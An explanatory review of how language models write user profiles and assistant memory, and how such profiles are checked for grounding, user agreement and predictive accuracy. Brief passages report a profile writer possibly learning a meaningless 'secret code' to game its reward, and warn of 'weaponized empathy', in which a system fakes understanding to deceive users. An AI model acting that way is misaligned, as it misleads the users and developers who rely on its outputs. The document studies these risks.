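# Written user profiles and memory summaries in AI assistants: how users rate them and how well they predict

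## What a written user profile is and the three ways to check one

A written user profile is a plain-language description of a person's tastes, values or circumstances that a language model writes from records of that person. The records may be chats, emails, film ratings or a listening history. Recommender systems, the software that ranks films, songs or products for each customer, can work from such a profile, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT keep similar text about their users as memory. A profile of an invented film viewer, Nadia, might read:

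> You love character-driven dramas. You enjoy films from many countries. You stay away from horror.

Most recommender systems represent a person with an embedding rather than a written profile. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program learns from many people's ratings or clicks. In a common design, every film has a list of the same length, and the system scores a film by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results. If Nadia's list is (0.8, −0.3, 0.5) and a film's list is (0.9, 0.2, −0.1), the film scores 0.72 − 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.61. A film with the list (−0.2, 0.7, 0.4) scores −0.17 and ranks lower for her. Real embeddings are much longer.

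The method recommends well, but the numbers in the list have no labels. Nadia could not tell what taste the 0.8 stands for, and if her recommendations were poor, she would not know which number to change. Her only remedy would be to change her viewing history substantially, as *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) points out.

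### Where the idea came from

An early version used templates instead of a language model. In *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation*, Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019) averaged a person's ratings of all films with a given tag, such as "action", and turned the strongest results into sentences. Some sentences combined two tags, such as one saying that the person dislikes science fiction unless it involves space exploration. The researchers showed 122 people the top statements drawn from their own ratings. Leaving aside the example film attached to each statement, participants fully accepted 57% of the single-tag statements and 34% of the two-tag statements. The researchers then replaced the rejected statements with the next candidates, but the quality of the recommendations did not change significantly. They suspected that they had made too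 little use of the feedback, since they dropped rejected statements but gave no extra weight to confirmed ones.

*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) is the starting point for free-text profiles. It proposed that a system should summarise a person's history in a short text and then recommend from that text alone. "Scrutable" means short and clear enough for the person to review and edit. The summary has to be short because a longer one, though it can hold more detail, takes more effort to check.

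They illustrated the proposal with a made-up viewer who has rated nine films and disliked *The Hangover*, a comedy about a drunken stag party. The first summary includes a dislike of romantic comedies. The low rating could reflect either that or a dislike of films about drunken behaviour. The viewer knows the second is right and corrects the summary, adding that refined romantic comedies are welcome. *Roman Holiday* and *Arrival* then replace *The Waterboy* and *The Green Mile* in the recommendations.

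The most obvious reason to make a profile readable is so that users can correct its mistakes. Radlinski and colleagues add that people's interests change, that systems keep recommending a topic long after a passing interest has faded, and that people may want to watch something different from what they have watched so far. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) gives further cases that may not show up in a viewing history, such as a viewer with a particular sensitivity or a parent choosing a film to watch with children.

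Radlinski and colleagues proposed that the sentences in a profile should be ones that users would write about themselves, or would agree with when they read them, and that the same sentences should also lead to good recommendations. They called these two roles very different and expected each to need its own evaluation.

### Three checks

A statement about a user is **grounded** if the record of what that user said or did supports it. Anyone who has the record can check this. In *Descriptive History Representations*, Tennenholtz, Jeong and colleagues (2025) gave paid raters a person's history and the profile a model had written from it. The raters, who did not know the person, scored from 1 to 5 how accurately and coherently the profile summarised the history.

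A **fidelity rating** is the described person's own judgement of how well a profile or statement fits them. This check is often missing because much of the research on profiles uses public collections of ratings and reviews, and researchers cannot question the anonymous people who wrote them. Fidelity ratings can also be lenient. In *Cognitive Twins* (2026), people judged a written model of their own thinking, and their agreement was about 7 percent higher than an automatic score that matched individual points of information. Participants accepted a statement when its core meaning felt right, even if the wording differed from their journal entries.

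**Predictive accuracy** is how well a model can use a profile to predict that person's choices or ratings, tested on ones the profile's writer did not use. Testers set aside some choices for this purpose, called held-out choices. Without held-out choices, a profile that only listed everything Nadia had watched would get a perfect score.

Predictions from profiles can improve a lot while the profiles' grounding scores barely change. Tennenholtz and colleagues trained a model to write profiles that help answer questions about a person's later ratings. On MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, the grounding score that human raters gave to profiles by Gemma 12B, a Google model, rose only from 4.58 to 4.71. The share of film pairs in which a model picked the person's preferred film rose from 58% to 84%. Part of that gain came from training the predictor as well. The profiles probably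 improved too, because human readers without such training also tended to predict better from the new ones.

Studies often have no fidelity rating to compare with the other measures. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) used language models to condense examples of a person's judgements into a short description of that person's values. The descriptions kept at least 70% of the information in the examples that was useful for predicting further judgements. The paper left the question of whether people feel well represented by the descriptions to future work.

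### An invented case

Suppose a language model has a year of Nadia's viewing, with a note of which films she finished, and writes two profiles from it. Profile A is the one above. Profile B reads:

> You mostly finish films under 100 minutes. You return to films you have already seen. You give up on subtitled films on weeknights.

| Check | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding: statements the record supports | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
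| Fidelity rating by Nadia, from 1 to 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Predictive accuracy: held-out two-way choices | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Profile A easily passes the first check, since Nadia finished many dramas from many countries and started no horror films. Profile B contains a guess, because the record shows that she abandoned subtitled films but not on which days of the week. Nadia likes A but dislikes B, because it makes her sound lazy and she thinks of herself as an adventurous viewer.

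In the test, a model predicts ten later choices Nadia made between two films. Nearly all the films were dramas and none was horror, so Profile A gave the model little help. It got five right, the average score for random guessing. Eight of the pairs had a short film and a long one, and Nadia chose the short one in seven of them. With Profile B, the model got those seven right and one of the other two pairs, for a total of eight.

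Ten choices are too few to show whether a profile can predict what a real person will choose. Someone guessing by coin toss would get eight or more right about 5.5% of the time (56 of the 1,024 possible sequences), and a profile that predicts 65% of choices correctly in the long run would still get five or fewer right about one time in four. Getting at least 80 out of 100 right would be much stronger evidence, since coin tosses would do that well less than once in a billion attempts.

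The score also needs to be compared with what a model could achieve without knowing anything about Nadia. If picking the more popular film of each pair gets eight right, Profile B has added nothing. Popularity is a strong baseline. In the user study by Balog and colleagues, a list of the most popular films beat two standard personalised methods on all four measures.

### Why the checks disagree

People watch films on other services, share accounts and leave most of their lives out of their chats, so the record is partial. A statement can follow from everything in the record and still miss what the person cares about most. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, by Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), one listener noted that reggae, which they listened to regularly, did not appear at all. The study also found that listeners' ratings were only weakly correlated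 with recommendation accuracy.

People also know themselves imperfectly. Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they prefer, from revealed preferences, what they choose. Radlinski and colleagues warned that a summary may match either one without matching the other. The two differ partly because people misjudge themselves and partly because their statements reflect their aspirations. One such misjudgment is the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept vague or flattering descriptions as uniquely true of oneself. As an example of aspiration, Nadia may approve of Profile A because she would like to be that viewer, and in that case her rating is sincere but a poor guide to what she watches.

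A third source of disagreement is that a statement can be true of a person in general and still may not help predict a particular choice. This would be so even if the record were complete and Nadia knew herself perfectly. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) measured how much this matters for language models that predict people's answers in surveys and experiments.

They first split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. In an invented example on a scale from 0 to 100, people on average rate jazz at 55 and cilantro at 60, and one person rates them at 80 and 25. That person's deviations are +25 and −35, with a mean of −5. The −5 reflects the person's general tendency to rate things slightly below average. Subtracting it leaves +30 for jazz and −30 for cilantro, which a description of the person can recover only if it contains something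 related to jazz or cilantro.

One dataset asked the same people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, which allowed Ahn and colleagues to separate lasting differences from noise. Noise made up 38.8% of the variation in how people's answers deviated from the average, and no profile could predict it because people did not repeat it themselves. General differences between people made up 6.4%, and lasting differences tied to particular questions made up 54.8%. The language model recovered about a third of the general part and about a tenth of the question-specific part. In all four datasets they examined, predicting the average answer for everybody scored higher than the language model.

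In the main tests on this dataset and a related one, these models had long records of each person's earlier survey answers, so a lack of general information about the person is unlikely to explain the poor predictions. The models' success depended on whether the information related to the question. On ten items about support for policies, the question-specific signal that the model recovered came to 13.4 percentage points of the variation, compared with 0.4 on 29 items about other matters. Some of the failure is still due to the model. A simple statistical method using the same records, and trained on other participants' answers to each question, explained 15.35% of the variation in deviations, compared with 5.28% for the language model. A poor prediction can therefore mean that the description lacks the relevant fact or that the model did not use it.

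### Approval as a test of learned values

Developers face the same problem when they try to teach AI systems what people value. The main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts by training a model to predict which of two options a person will choose. The model gives each option a score u, which is a weighted sum of the option's features, and the weights represent the person's preferences. The probability that the person chooses option a over option b is then 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b))), which is 50% when the scores are equal and nearly 100% when a's score is much higher.

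It is hard to infer preferences from choices because two options may differ in thousands of features at once, and many sets of weights on those features fit the same choices (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026, *From Weights to Words*). A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably wanted small classes, but the choice also fits a preference for names that come earlier in the alphabet. If Nadia had already seen every short film she chose, we could not tell from her choices whether she preferred short films or familiar ones.

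Asking the person is an obvious way to decide between explanations, but the model's inferences must first be put into words the person can read. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this in two experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. They measured accuracy on held-out choices and participants' endorsement separately. Other work relies on the person's judgement alone. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot for a month and then examine what an AI system had inferred about their values. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values.

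For statements about a person's values, the person's considered agreement is a separate check that predicting held-out choices cannot replace. Yun and colleagues distinguish values, what a person deems important, from preferences, what a person selects over something else. Someone may value patience and still lose their temper every day. A profile that records this value is correct, but a forecast based on it will fail.

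A user may rate a profile highly because it summarizes the record fairly, matches an ideal they hold, flatters them or shows real insight into what they will do, and the rating alone doesn't show which. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses the appearance of understanding to deceive or misdirect people, and a user's approval would not protect against this. Developers who use approval to test an inferred model of someone's values need to show which of these reasons explains it. If they claim that the model will act as the person would choose, they need to test it on held-out choices, meaning choices the person made that were not used to build the model.

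## How a model writes a profile from a person's history and predicts from it

Recommender systems that use written profiles usually have two models. One writes a short profile from part of a person's history, and the other uses that profile to estimate ratings or rank items. Information about the person can be lost at each of the four steps from history to prediction.

### From history to prediction

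A long history may not fit into a prompt, so developers first select part of it. The Netflix ranking system described in *GenRec* (2026) keeps recent viewing in detail and omits or briefly summarizes older viewing. If Nadia watched a western every week until two years ago, her profile might not mention westerns at all. Longer histories do not always help. When Tennenholtz and colleagues trained profiles on MovieLens, they got the best recommendations from about 5 to 10 ratings per person, and results tended to get worse with more.

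Next, software describes the selected items in words. A description may give only a title and a rating, or add the genre, the plot and the person's own review. It usually leaves out who else liked the same film, which is the information that embeddings capture best. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) compared several kinds of description for hundreds of users of a video service by checking each summary of a user's interests against topics the user had clicked on. The researchers chose to list video titles in groups of similar videos. Grouping can hide the order of viewing, which would help the model tell a new interest from an old one.

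The writer then summarises the descriptions, usually under a prompt for general preferences in a limited space, so themes replace single films. A profile might list long-running comedies among Nadia's preferences without naming the one she watches every night. Ramos and colleagues noticed that their writers also sometimes added actors or characters who were not mentioned in the reviews. These guesses may help the predictor if they are right, but they may be false.

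Finally, the predictor gets the profile and one or more candidate items. Some predictors are language models that answer with a rating or a choice. Others convert the profile into an embedding and look for items with similar embeddings, which makes it practical to search a large catalogue. Either kind can fail to use a detail in the profile.

### Root mean squared error and recall at 10

Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures how far predicted ratings are from real ones. For each rating, the tester subtracts the real value from the prediction and squares the result. The RMSE is the square root of the average of these squares:

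RMSE = √( (1/N) × Σ (predicted − actual)² )

Suppose Nadia gives three films 4, 2 and 5 stars, and the predictions were 4, 3 and 3. The errors are 0, 1 and −2, their squares are 0, 1 and 4, and the average square is 1.67. The RMSE is the square root of that average, 1.29 stars. A lower RMSE is better, and because the errors are squared, a two-star error counts four times as much as a one-star error.

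For systems that rank items, recall at 10 is the share of a person's held-out items that appear in the system's top ten. If Nadia later watches four films and one of them was in the system's top ten for her, her recall at 10 is 0.25. Some tests hold out only one item per person, so each person scores 0 or 1, and the average is the share of people whose item was in the top ten.

The usual baseline is matrix factorization, a common way to learn embeddings from all users' ratings. The three designs that follow date from 2024 and use language models far weaker than those of late 2026. Their scores are therefore mainly of historical interest, but the designs show what a profile has to do to be useful.

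### User Profile Recommendation

Ramos and colleagues built their system, User Profile Recommendation, on reviews of films from Amazon and of hotels from TripAdvisor. Each record in their data has a rating, one sentence from the review and the main feature that the sentence mentions, such as "pool". The system looks for the features that matter most to each person. It rescales ratings to run from −1 to 1 and gives each feature a score:

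score = |average rating| × coverage × significance

Coverage is the share of the person's reviews that concern the feature. Significance is the size of the average rating divided by its standard error, capped at 2, so features with few or inconsistent ratings count for less.

In an invented example, a guest has written 20 hotel reviews. Eight are about pools, with an average rating of 0.6, and two are about noise, with an average of −0.9. If both features reach the maximum significance, pools score 0.6 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.48 and noise scores 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.18. The formula gives more weight to what a person mentions often, so a strong dislike that the guest rarely mentions can be left out of the profile even if it decides where they book.

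A small version of Llama 2 or Mistral writes the profile from five random sentences for each of the top five features. The profile is one first-person paragraph of at most 200 tokens (words or parts of words). It therefore draws on at most 25 sentences, although the average Amazon user in the data had written 60 reviews. For one user who had written about watching 8 to 10 films on Elizabeth I, the profile mentions those films and a liking for historical drama. It also includes a detail that fits nearly everyone, that the user enjoys "a talented performance".

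The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to predict a rating from a profile and a title. Its RMSE was within about 2% of matrix factorization's on both films and hotels. This looks impressive because matrix factorization learned from all the ratings, while GPT-2 had only a paragraph about each person.

Five master's students also judged 50 profiles from each dataset. Given the user's reviews, they found 90% of the film profiles relevant to the user and 95% fluent, but only 75% concise. The students were reading about other people, so their ratings don't measure fidelity. The relevance question comes closest to checking whether the profiles are grounded in the reviews.

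### What the 2026 reproduction found

Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, retrained the predictor on the original profiles and corrected code that had used the test data to validate the model during training. The RMSE on films rose slightly, from 0.944 to 0.952, and stayed between 0.947 and 0.960 in five further runs with different random starting points. The original result therefore holds up, but their further tests suggest a different interpretation of it.

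One study used a model to predict ratings for every combination of 25 profiles and 24 items, then measured what made the predictions vary. When the model got each item's title but no description, 48.3% of the variation came from the item and 47.6% from the profile. The other 4.1% came from the match between the two, meaning that a profile raised the ratings of some items more than others. The match's share rose to 16.1% when the model also got item descriptions.

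A profile in this system mostly determines how generous a person's predicted ratings are. Suppose three films have predicted ratings of 4.1, 3.8 and 3.5 for an average viewer. A generous viewer's profile adds 0.3 to each, and a strict viewer's profile subtracts 0.4. Both adjustments can lower the RMSE, but the films are ranked in the same order for both viewers. Edits to a profile also shifted predicted ratings by about the same amount in every genre.

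For each of 200 users, Mamie and van den Bergh ranked one item the user had liked among 99 the user had never reviewed. The profile system placed the liked item ahead of about 54% of the others when it had only titles, and 51% when it also had descriptions. Random ranking would average 50%. Ranking by popularity alone reached 70%, partly because the liked items were about twice as popular as the others.

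The written profile may not be the cause of the poor result, because matrix factorization trained to predict ratings did no better, at 55%, while a version trained to rank items reached 81%. Mamie and van den Bergh point out that people review only what they chose to watch, so a system that learns from ratings alone gets no examples of a bad match between a person and a film. Ramos and colleagues had also reported good rankings, but their test only reordered items that each user had already picked. A low RMSE is therefore weak evidence that a profile can predict what somebody will choose.

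### The Language-based Factorization Model

Dai, Zhou and Joachims (2024), in *Language-Based User Profiles for Recommendation*, tested choices as well as ratings. They called their design a Language-based Factorization Model because a text takes the place of the person's list of numbers in matrix factorization. An encoder, which is their term for the writer, gets a list of films with the person's ratings. The prompt asks why the person likes or dislikes certain films, in under 100 words and without titles. A decoder, the predictor, gets the resulting summary and answers one of three questions:

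- How many stars out of five would this person give a new film?
- Which of two films did the person rate higher?
- Which of two films is the person more likely to have watched?

The researchers trained neither model. They tested the design on 300 MovieLens users with exactly 150 ratings each and varied how many of those ratings the encoder received. For comparison, they gave the same language model the ratings themselves. Replacing the ratings with a summary did not consistently reduce accuracy on the two questions about pairs. The model predicted star ratings better from the full list than from a summary when the list was long. Summaries of 200 words were not consistently better than summaries of 50.

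Some of the error came from the decoder rather than the summary. The decoder sometimes produced "4 or 4.5 out of 5" or gave no rating, and in those cases the researchers substituted an average rating. It also tended to predict whole stars, which adds error however good the summary is. Matrix factorization was weaker when data was scarce but improved greatly with ratings from other users, which the untrained language models could not use.

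The example summaries show that a profile can be grounded in a person's history and still be useless for prediction. One summary, written from ten ratings, described a taste for intricate plots and suspense. Another, written from thirty, began "You enjoy movies with high ratings" and then listed titles, against the instructions. People do like the films they rate highly, but knowing this does not help predict whether they will like a new one.

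### Training a profile to predict

An untrained writer gets no feedback on whether its profiles help the predictor. Training a writer is difficult because there is often no single correct profile to imitate, as *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) notes. That paper has the writer produce several profiles of the same person and rewards the ones that lead to better rankings. Gao, Dai and colleagues used the same idea earlier in *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles* (2024).

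Their writer gets four items that a person has reviewed on Amazon, with descriptions and the reviews, and writes two different profiles. For each profile, the predictor ranks the whole catalogue by comparing embeddings. The training then makes the writer more likely to produce the profile that put the person's next item higher. In the ideal case, the update follows this rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(ηU)

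Here U is the quality of the ranking, from 0 to 1, and η sets how strongly the writer responds to it. Suppose there are only two possible profiles, equally likely at first, whose rankings score 0.6 and 0.2, and η is 5. Their weights are e³ ≈ 20.1 and e¹ ≈ 2.7, so their probabilities become 88% and 12%. The researchers alternated this step with training the predictor, which learned to place a profile's embedding close to that of the person's next item and far from those of other items.

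On films, with Llama 3 8B as the writer, training both the writer and the predictor raised the share of people whose next film appeared in the top 20 from 5.4% to 9.7%. Training only the predictor achieved most of this gain, reaching 9.4%, while training only the writer reached 7.6%. If the 10,533 films were ordered at random, the share would be 0.2%. On books, training the writer mattered more. With Gemma 2B, a smaller model, training only the writer raised the figure from 34.0% to 42.1%, while training only the predictor raised it to 35.9%.

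If a model that writes profiles is rewarded only for how well they predict, it could learn odd phrases that move the embedding in the right direction but mean nothing to a person. Gao and colleagues call this a "secret code" and point to an earlier case in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model. They therefore penalised the profile-writing model for moving too far from its earlier versions, and gave a fixed low score to any profile over the length limit. These penalties favour ordinary prose, but they do not check whether the profile's statements are true.

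Gao and colleagues recruited 150 online workers to test whether people could still use the profiles. Each worker read nine texts about different viewers and guessed which of two films each viewer watched next. They were right 58.9% of the time with trained profiles and 54.7% with untrained ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.20). Many untrained profiles also had missing line breaks or stray spaces, which may have made them harder to read. When the workers read the full item descriptions and reviews instead of a profile, they were right 57.1% of the time and took about 35 seconds per question, compared with 29 with a profile.

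The result is good evidence against a secret code, since strangers could not have used one. It does not show that the profiles fit the people they describe because, unlike the study of Deezer listeners by Sguerra and colleagues, the test did not ask those people. Training could in principle favour profiles like Nadia's Profile B, which she disliked even though it predicted well.

### Keeping a profile up to date

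People keep watching and buying things, so a profile goes out of date. Rewriting all profiles every day can be too expensive. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a job platform with over 1.4 billion members that updates up to 25 million profiles a day. The platform picks members whose profiles have probably changed, for example because they applied for a job.

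*LLM-based User Profile Management for Recommender System* (Bang and Song, 2025) proposed PURE, a system with three parts. An extractor reads each new review and lists the person's likes and dislikes and the product features that matter to them. An updater merges these lists with the existing profile and removes repetition and contradictions. A recommender then ranks 20 products, one of which the person bought. The test starts at a person's fourth purchase and repeats at each later one.

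The table gives results for video games with the prompt that worked best for the full system. The recommender always had the list of past purchases, so the profile only added to it. The ranking score would be 100 if the purchased game always came first.

| Information besides past purchases | Ranking score | Average input in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 268 |
| All reviews, unprocessed | 31.3 | 29,389 |
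| Extracted lists, no updater | 38.2 | 804 |
| Extracted lists, with updater | 35.6 | 592 |

The extracted lists helped much more than the reviews they came from. The model was small, with 3 billion parameters, and the unprocessed reviews made its input about 37 times as long as the lists did. A larger model might predict better from the reviews. The updater shortened the input by a quarter but lowered the score, possibly because it removed informative repetition. If a person praises the story in ten game reviews, merging that praise into one statement hides how much they care about stories.

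Other systems give the writer only the old profile and the newest items, so it cannot go back to earlier records. *KVUse* (2026) uses such a loop, with a separate prompt that scores one candidate item at a time. If the first profile leaves out Nadia's westerns, later versions will not mention them until she watches another one, and a wrong statement can stay in the profile just as long.

### Profiles against the history and matrix factorization

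Gagliano, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Using Language Models for Music Recommendations with Natural-Language Profiles*, compared profile-based predictions for 192 listeners with matrix factorization and with predictions from the listening history without a profile. Matrix factorization differs from a profile system in both data and method, so the second comparison is needed to help separate the causes of any lost accuracy. The researchers wrote profiles from half of the artists each person often played. A language model then ranked the other half among an equal number of artists from other people's lists. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that one of the person's own artists ranks above one from the other lists, so guessing scores 0.5.

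| Test | Measure | Profile | History without profile | Matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramos and colleagues, films | RMSE (lower is better) | 0.941–0.944 | not tested | 0.925 |
| Mamie and van den Bergh, films | RMSE | 0.952 | not in these runs | 0.925 |
| Mamie and van den Bergh, films, separate runs | RMSE | 1.062 | 1.043 | not in these runs |
| Gao and colleagues, films | Recall at 20 (higher is better) | 0.097 | 0.101 | 0.063 |
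| Gagliano and colleagues, artists | AUC (higher is better) | 0.74–0.77 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.82 |

In these tests, the profile predicted about as well as the history it came from. But the summary has to be long enough. When Gao and colleagues cut its maximum length from 512 tokens to 64, recall at 20 fell from 0.097 to 0.060. The trained profiles beat this basic form of matrix factorization but not the best embedding method in the same test, which reached 0.108.

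In the music study, both the profiles and the plain lists of artists did worse than matrix factorization, so the summary was probably not the main problem. The language model seems to have learned too little about the artists. It scored 0.81 on popular artists but only 0.74 on less popular ones, while matrix factorization scored 0.81 to 0.83 at every level of popularity.

Summaries did less well in a test on a commercial streaming service. *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of representing each of 10,000 users. One was the average of the embeddings of everything the person had watched, and the other was the embedding of a language model's summary of that viewing. With the same predictor design, recall at 10 was about 31% lower for the summaries.

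The loss came from people who returned to things they had watched before. An average of embeddings stays close to those items, while a summary describes themes instead of single titles. For the 1,761 people who watched nothing familiar in the test period, recall at 10 was about 19% higher with summaries. That difference was not statistically significant, but a smaller gain in recall at 100 was significant. Sabouri and colleagues could identify this group only after the test period, so a service would have to predict who is about to try something new.

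The summaries also made the recommendations much less varied. Across all users, the top-ten lists included about 80% fewer different titles than with averaged embeddings, and the titles were more popular. The researchers suspect that language models have learned more about well-known titles because people write more about them, but they did not test this explanation separately. If it is right, the system could recommend popular titles even when a profile accurately describes an unusual taste.

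## How chat assistants write memory, and whether it matches what users said

Chat assistants write descriptions of users from conversations, which are a messier record than ratings or viewing histories. Someone who asks for a cover letter, a lentil recipe and a bedtime story for a niece reveals a few facts about themselves, mixed with much that concerns other people. The assistant has to pick out the facts that describe the user, put them into words and detect when they are no longer true.

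### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI built ChatGPT's memory in three stages. The first, which it began testing in February 2024 and launched that April, was a list of saved memory entries, each a single statement about the user that ChatGPT can reuse in later conversations. Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself, and they could read and delete the entries in their settings. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a parent who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the parent later wants a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

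Saved entries went out of date because ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation. An entry saying the user was in Singapore, for example, could stay on the list long after the user had returned home. Entries could also contradict one another, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement reproduced in Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works*.

In April 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the list. In a method OpenAI calls "dreaming," a background process reviews the chat history and determines what to carry forward. According to *How Claude Thinks*, a commentary that compares ChatGPT with its rival Claude, ChatGPT combined the list that users controlled with a dense conversation summary that they could not see.

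The third stage came in June 2026, when OpenAI made a new version of dreaming the basis of the whole system. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the process now revises memory as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Users also got a memory summary, an overview of what ChatGPT has stored about them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes it as prose sorted under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can correct a passage, add to it or select "Don't mention this again".

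Some users preferred the list. One wrote in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, that the entries had served as a "lightweight configuration layer", meaning fixed settings for the assistant. A list suits that purpose because each entry keeps its wording until somebody changes it, while the new system keeps updating its summary. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the list.

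### What OpenAI's scores measure

OpenAI compared the three versions on three tests, and The Decoder reported the scores:

| Test | What ChatGPT has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Use a fact the user mentioned earlier, such as which camera they own | 41.5% (2024), 67.9% (2025), 82.8% (2026) |
| Preferences | Follow a known preference, such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian | rose from 31.4% to 71.3% |
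| Freshness | Answer correctly when the passage of time has changed the right answer | 52.2% (2025), 75.1% (2026) |

All three tests grade ChatGPT's replies, not the accuracy of the memory itself. OpenAI describes no test in which users read their own memory summary and judge how well it fits them. A reply can also pass when the memory is wrong about something unrelated. For example, the vegetarian's meal plan would still get full marks if the memory wrongly described the user as a keen golfer.

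The tests also do not measure predictive accuracy as this report uses the term. The vegetarian has already told ChatGPT about the diet, and the test measures whether ChatGPT acts on it. In a test with held-out choices, the assistant would have to predict which of two vegetarian dishes the person went on to cook. Good recall helps an assistant avoid obvious mistakes and may make people like its answers more, but an assistant could score 100% on all three tests and still predict the dish no better than chance.

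### The summary shown and the memory used

The memory summary covers only part of what ChatGPT can use. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, saved entries, files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. OpenAI does not explain what makes a detail unsuitable.

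A second feature, Sources, can appear below a reply and show which chat, entry, file or email contributed to it. Sources is more useful than the summary for tracing a particular mistake, but OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor either.

This gap limits what OpenAI can learn from a user's rating of the summary's fidelity. Nadia, the invented film viewer, might agree with every sentence of her summary, yet ChatGPT might still recommend a slasher film because of an old chat in which she planned a horror night for her brother. Her rating of the summary would be correct, but OpenAI could not learn anything from it about the chat that caused the bad recommendation.

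ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button makes it less likely to bring something up, but doesn't delete the original chat or file. To remove a saved fact completely, a user has to delete the entry and the chat where it first came up, then clear it from the summary, files and connected apps. Use of the button is also a poor measure of whether a statement was wrong, since people may use it on true statements that they find painful or tiresome.

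Anthropic shows users more of what Claude has stored. Claude used to write a summary of past conversations and refresh it every 24 hours, and some business customers still have that version. Since August 2026, most users have had a set of short files sorted by topic, which Claude updates during the conversation. Users can read, edit or delete each file, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says the files contain everything in Claude's memory. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats, and it links to the ones it used.

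By default, Claude does not save sensitive information to its memory files, such as details about health, religion or politics. Users can allow it to save these topics, but it never saves certain facts, including immigration status and criminal history. The default protects privacy but makes the files less complete. A user whose faith shapes most of their week could find every file accurate and still not recognise themselves in the files as a whole.

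### 2,050 memory entries from real users

Google's Gemini also carries information from one conversation to the next. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT because it has the most users and was the first of these assistants with a memory. Eighty regular users, most of them in Europe or the United States, obtained copies of their ChatGPT data under European data protection law and donated them to the study. Sixty-five had memory entries, 2,050 in all, or about 32 per person. All were saved entries of the older kind, so the results may not apply to the summaries ChatGPT has written since June 2026.

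To find out who had started each entry, the researchers first searched the message before it for words such as "remember", "store" and "save". They found a request in only 84 cases, or 4%, and concluded that ChatGPT had started the other 96%. The search terms they list are all English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. Even if the true number of requests were five times as high, ChatGPT would have started about 80% of the entries. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, by contrast, describes saved memories as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip.

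The accuracy of a memory entry depends partly on whether the user or ChatGPT started it. A user who dictates a fact knows what ChatGPT should store. When ChatGPT picks the fact itself, it has to infer whether a remark describes the user, and the user may never look at the result.

Dash and colleagues then measured grounding in several ways. The simplest was word overlap, the share of an entry's words that occur in the user's messages. Suppose Nadia writes, "My brother loves horror films, but I can't watch them," and ChatGPT saves "User loves horror films." The entry is false, but three of its four words occur in her message, so the overlap is 75%.

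The headline result, that 84% of the entries were directly grounded, comes from this measure. By the researchers' definition, it is the average share of matching words, so it does not mean that 84% of the entries were correct. It also depends on how much text they searched:

| Text compared with the entry | Average word overlap |
|---|---|
| The message that led to the entry | 47% |
| That message and the user's earlier ones in the conversation | 63% |
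| The same, plus memory entries from the conversation | 70% |
| The same, plus memory entries from past conversations | 84% |

Some of this rise is expected because a longer text contains more words that could match by chance. The last two rows also count entries that ChatGPT wrote itself. Many entries begin with "User", a word people rarely use for themselves, so adding older entries raises the overlap even if those entries are about something else. An early mistake can also count as support for a later one.

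A better measure came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the researchers used as a judge. It read each entry with the user's messages and earlier entries, and scored how well they supported it:

| Judge's verdict | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

The last two rows total about 185 entries, nearly three per person. Earlier entries do not seem to have inflated these scores much. On the judge's scale from 1 to 5, the average was 4.11 with only the user's messages from the current conversation and 4.25 with everything included.

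Two of the authors checked the judge by hand on 50 entries, ten chosen at random from each of the five scores. They agreed with each other 99% of the time and with the judge about 94% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge scored the entries as a careful person would, though ten entries per score give only a rough estimate of its error rate at each score.

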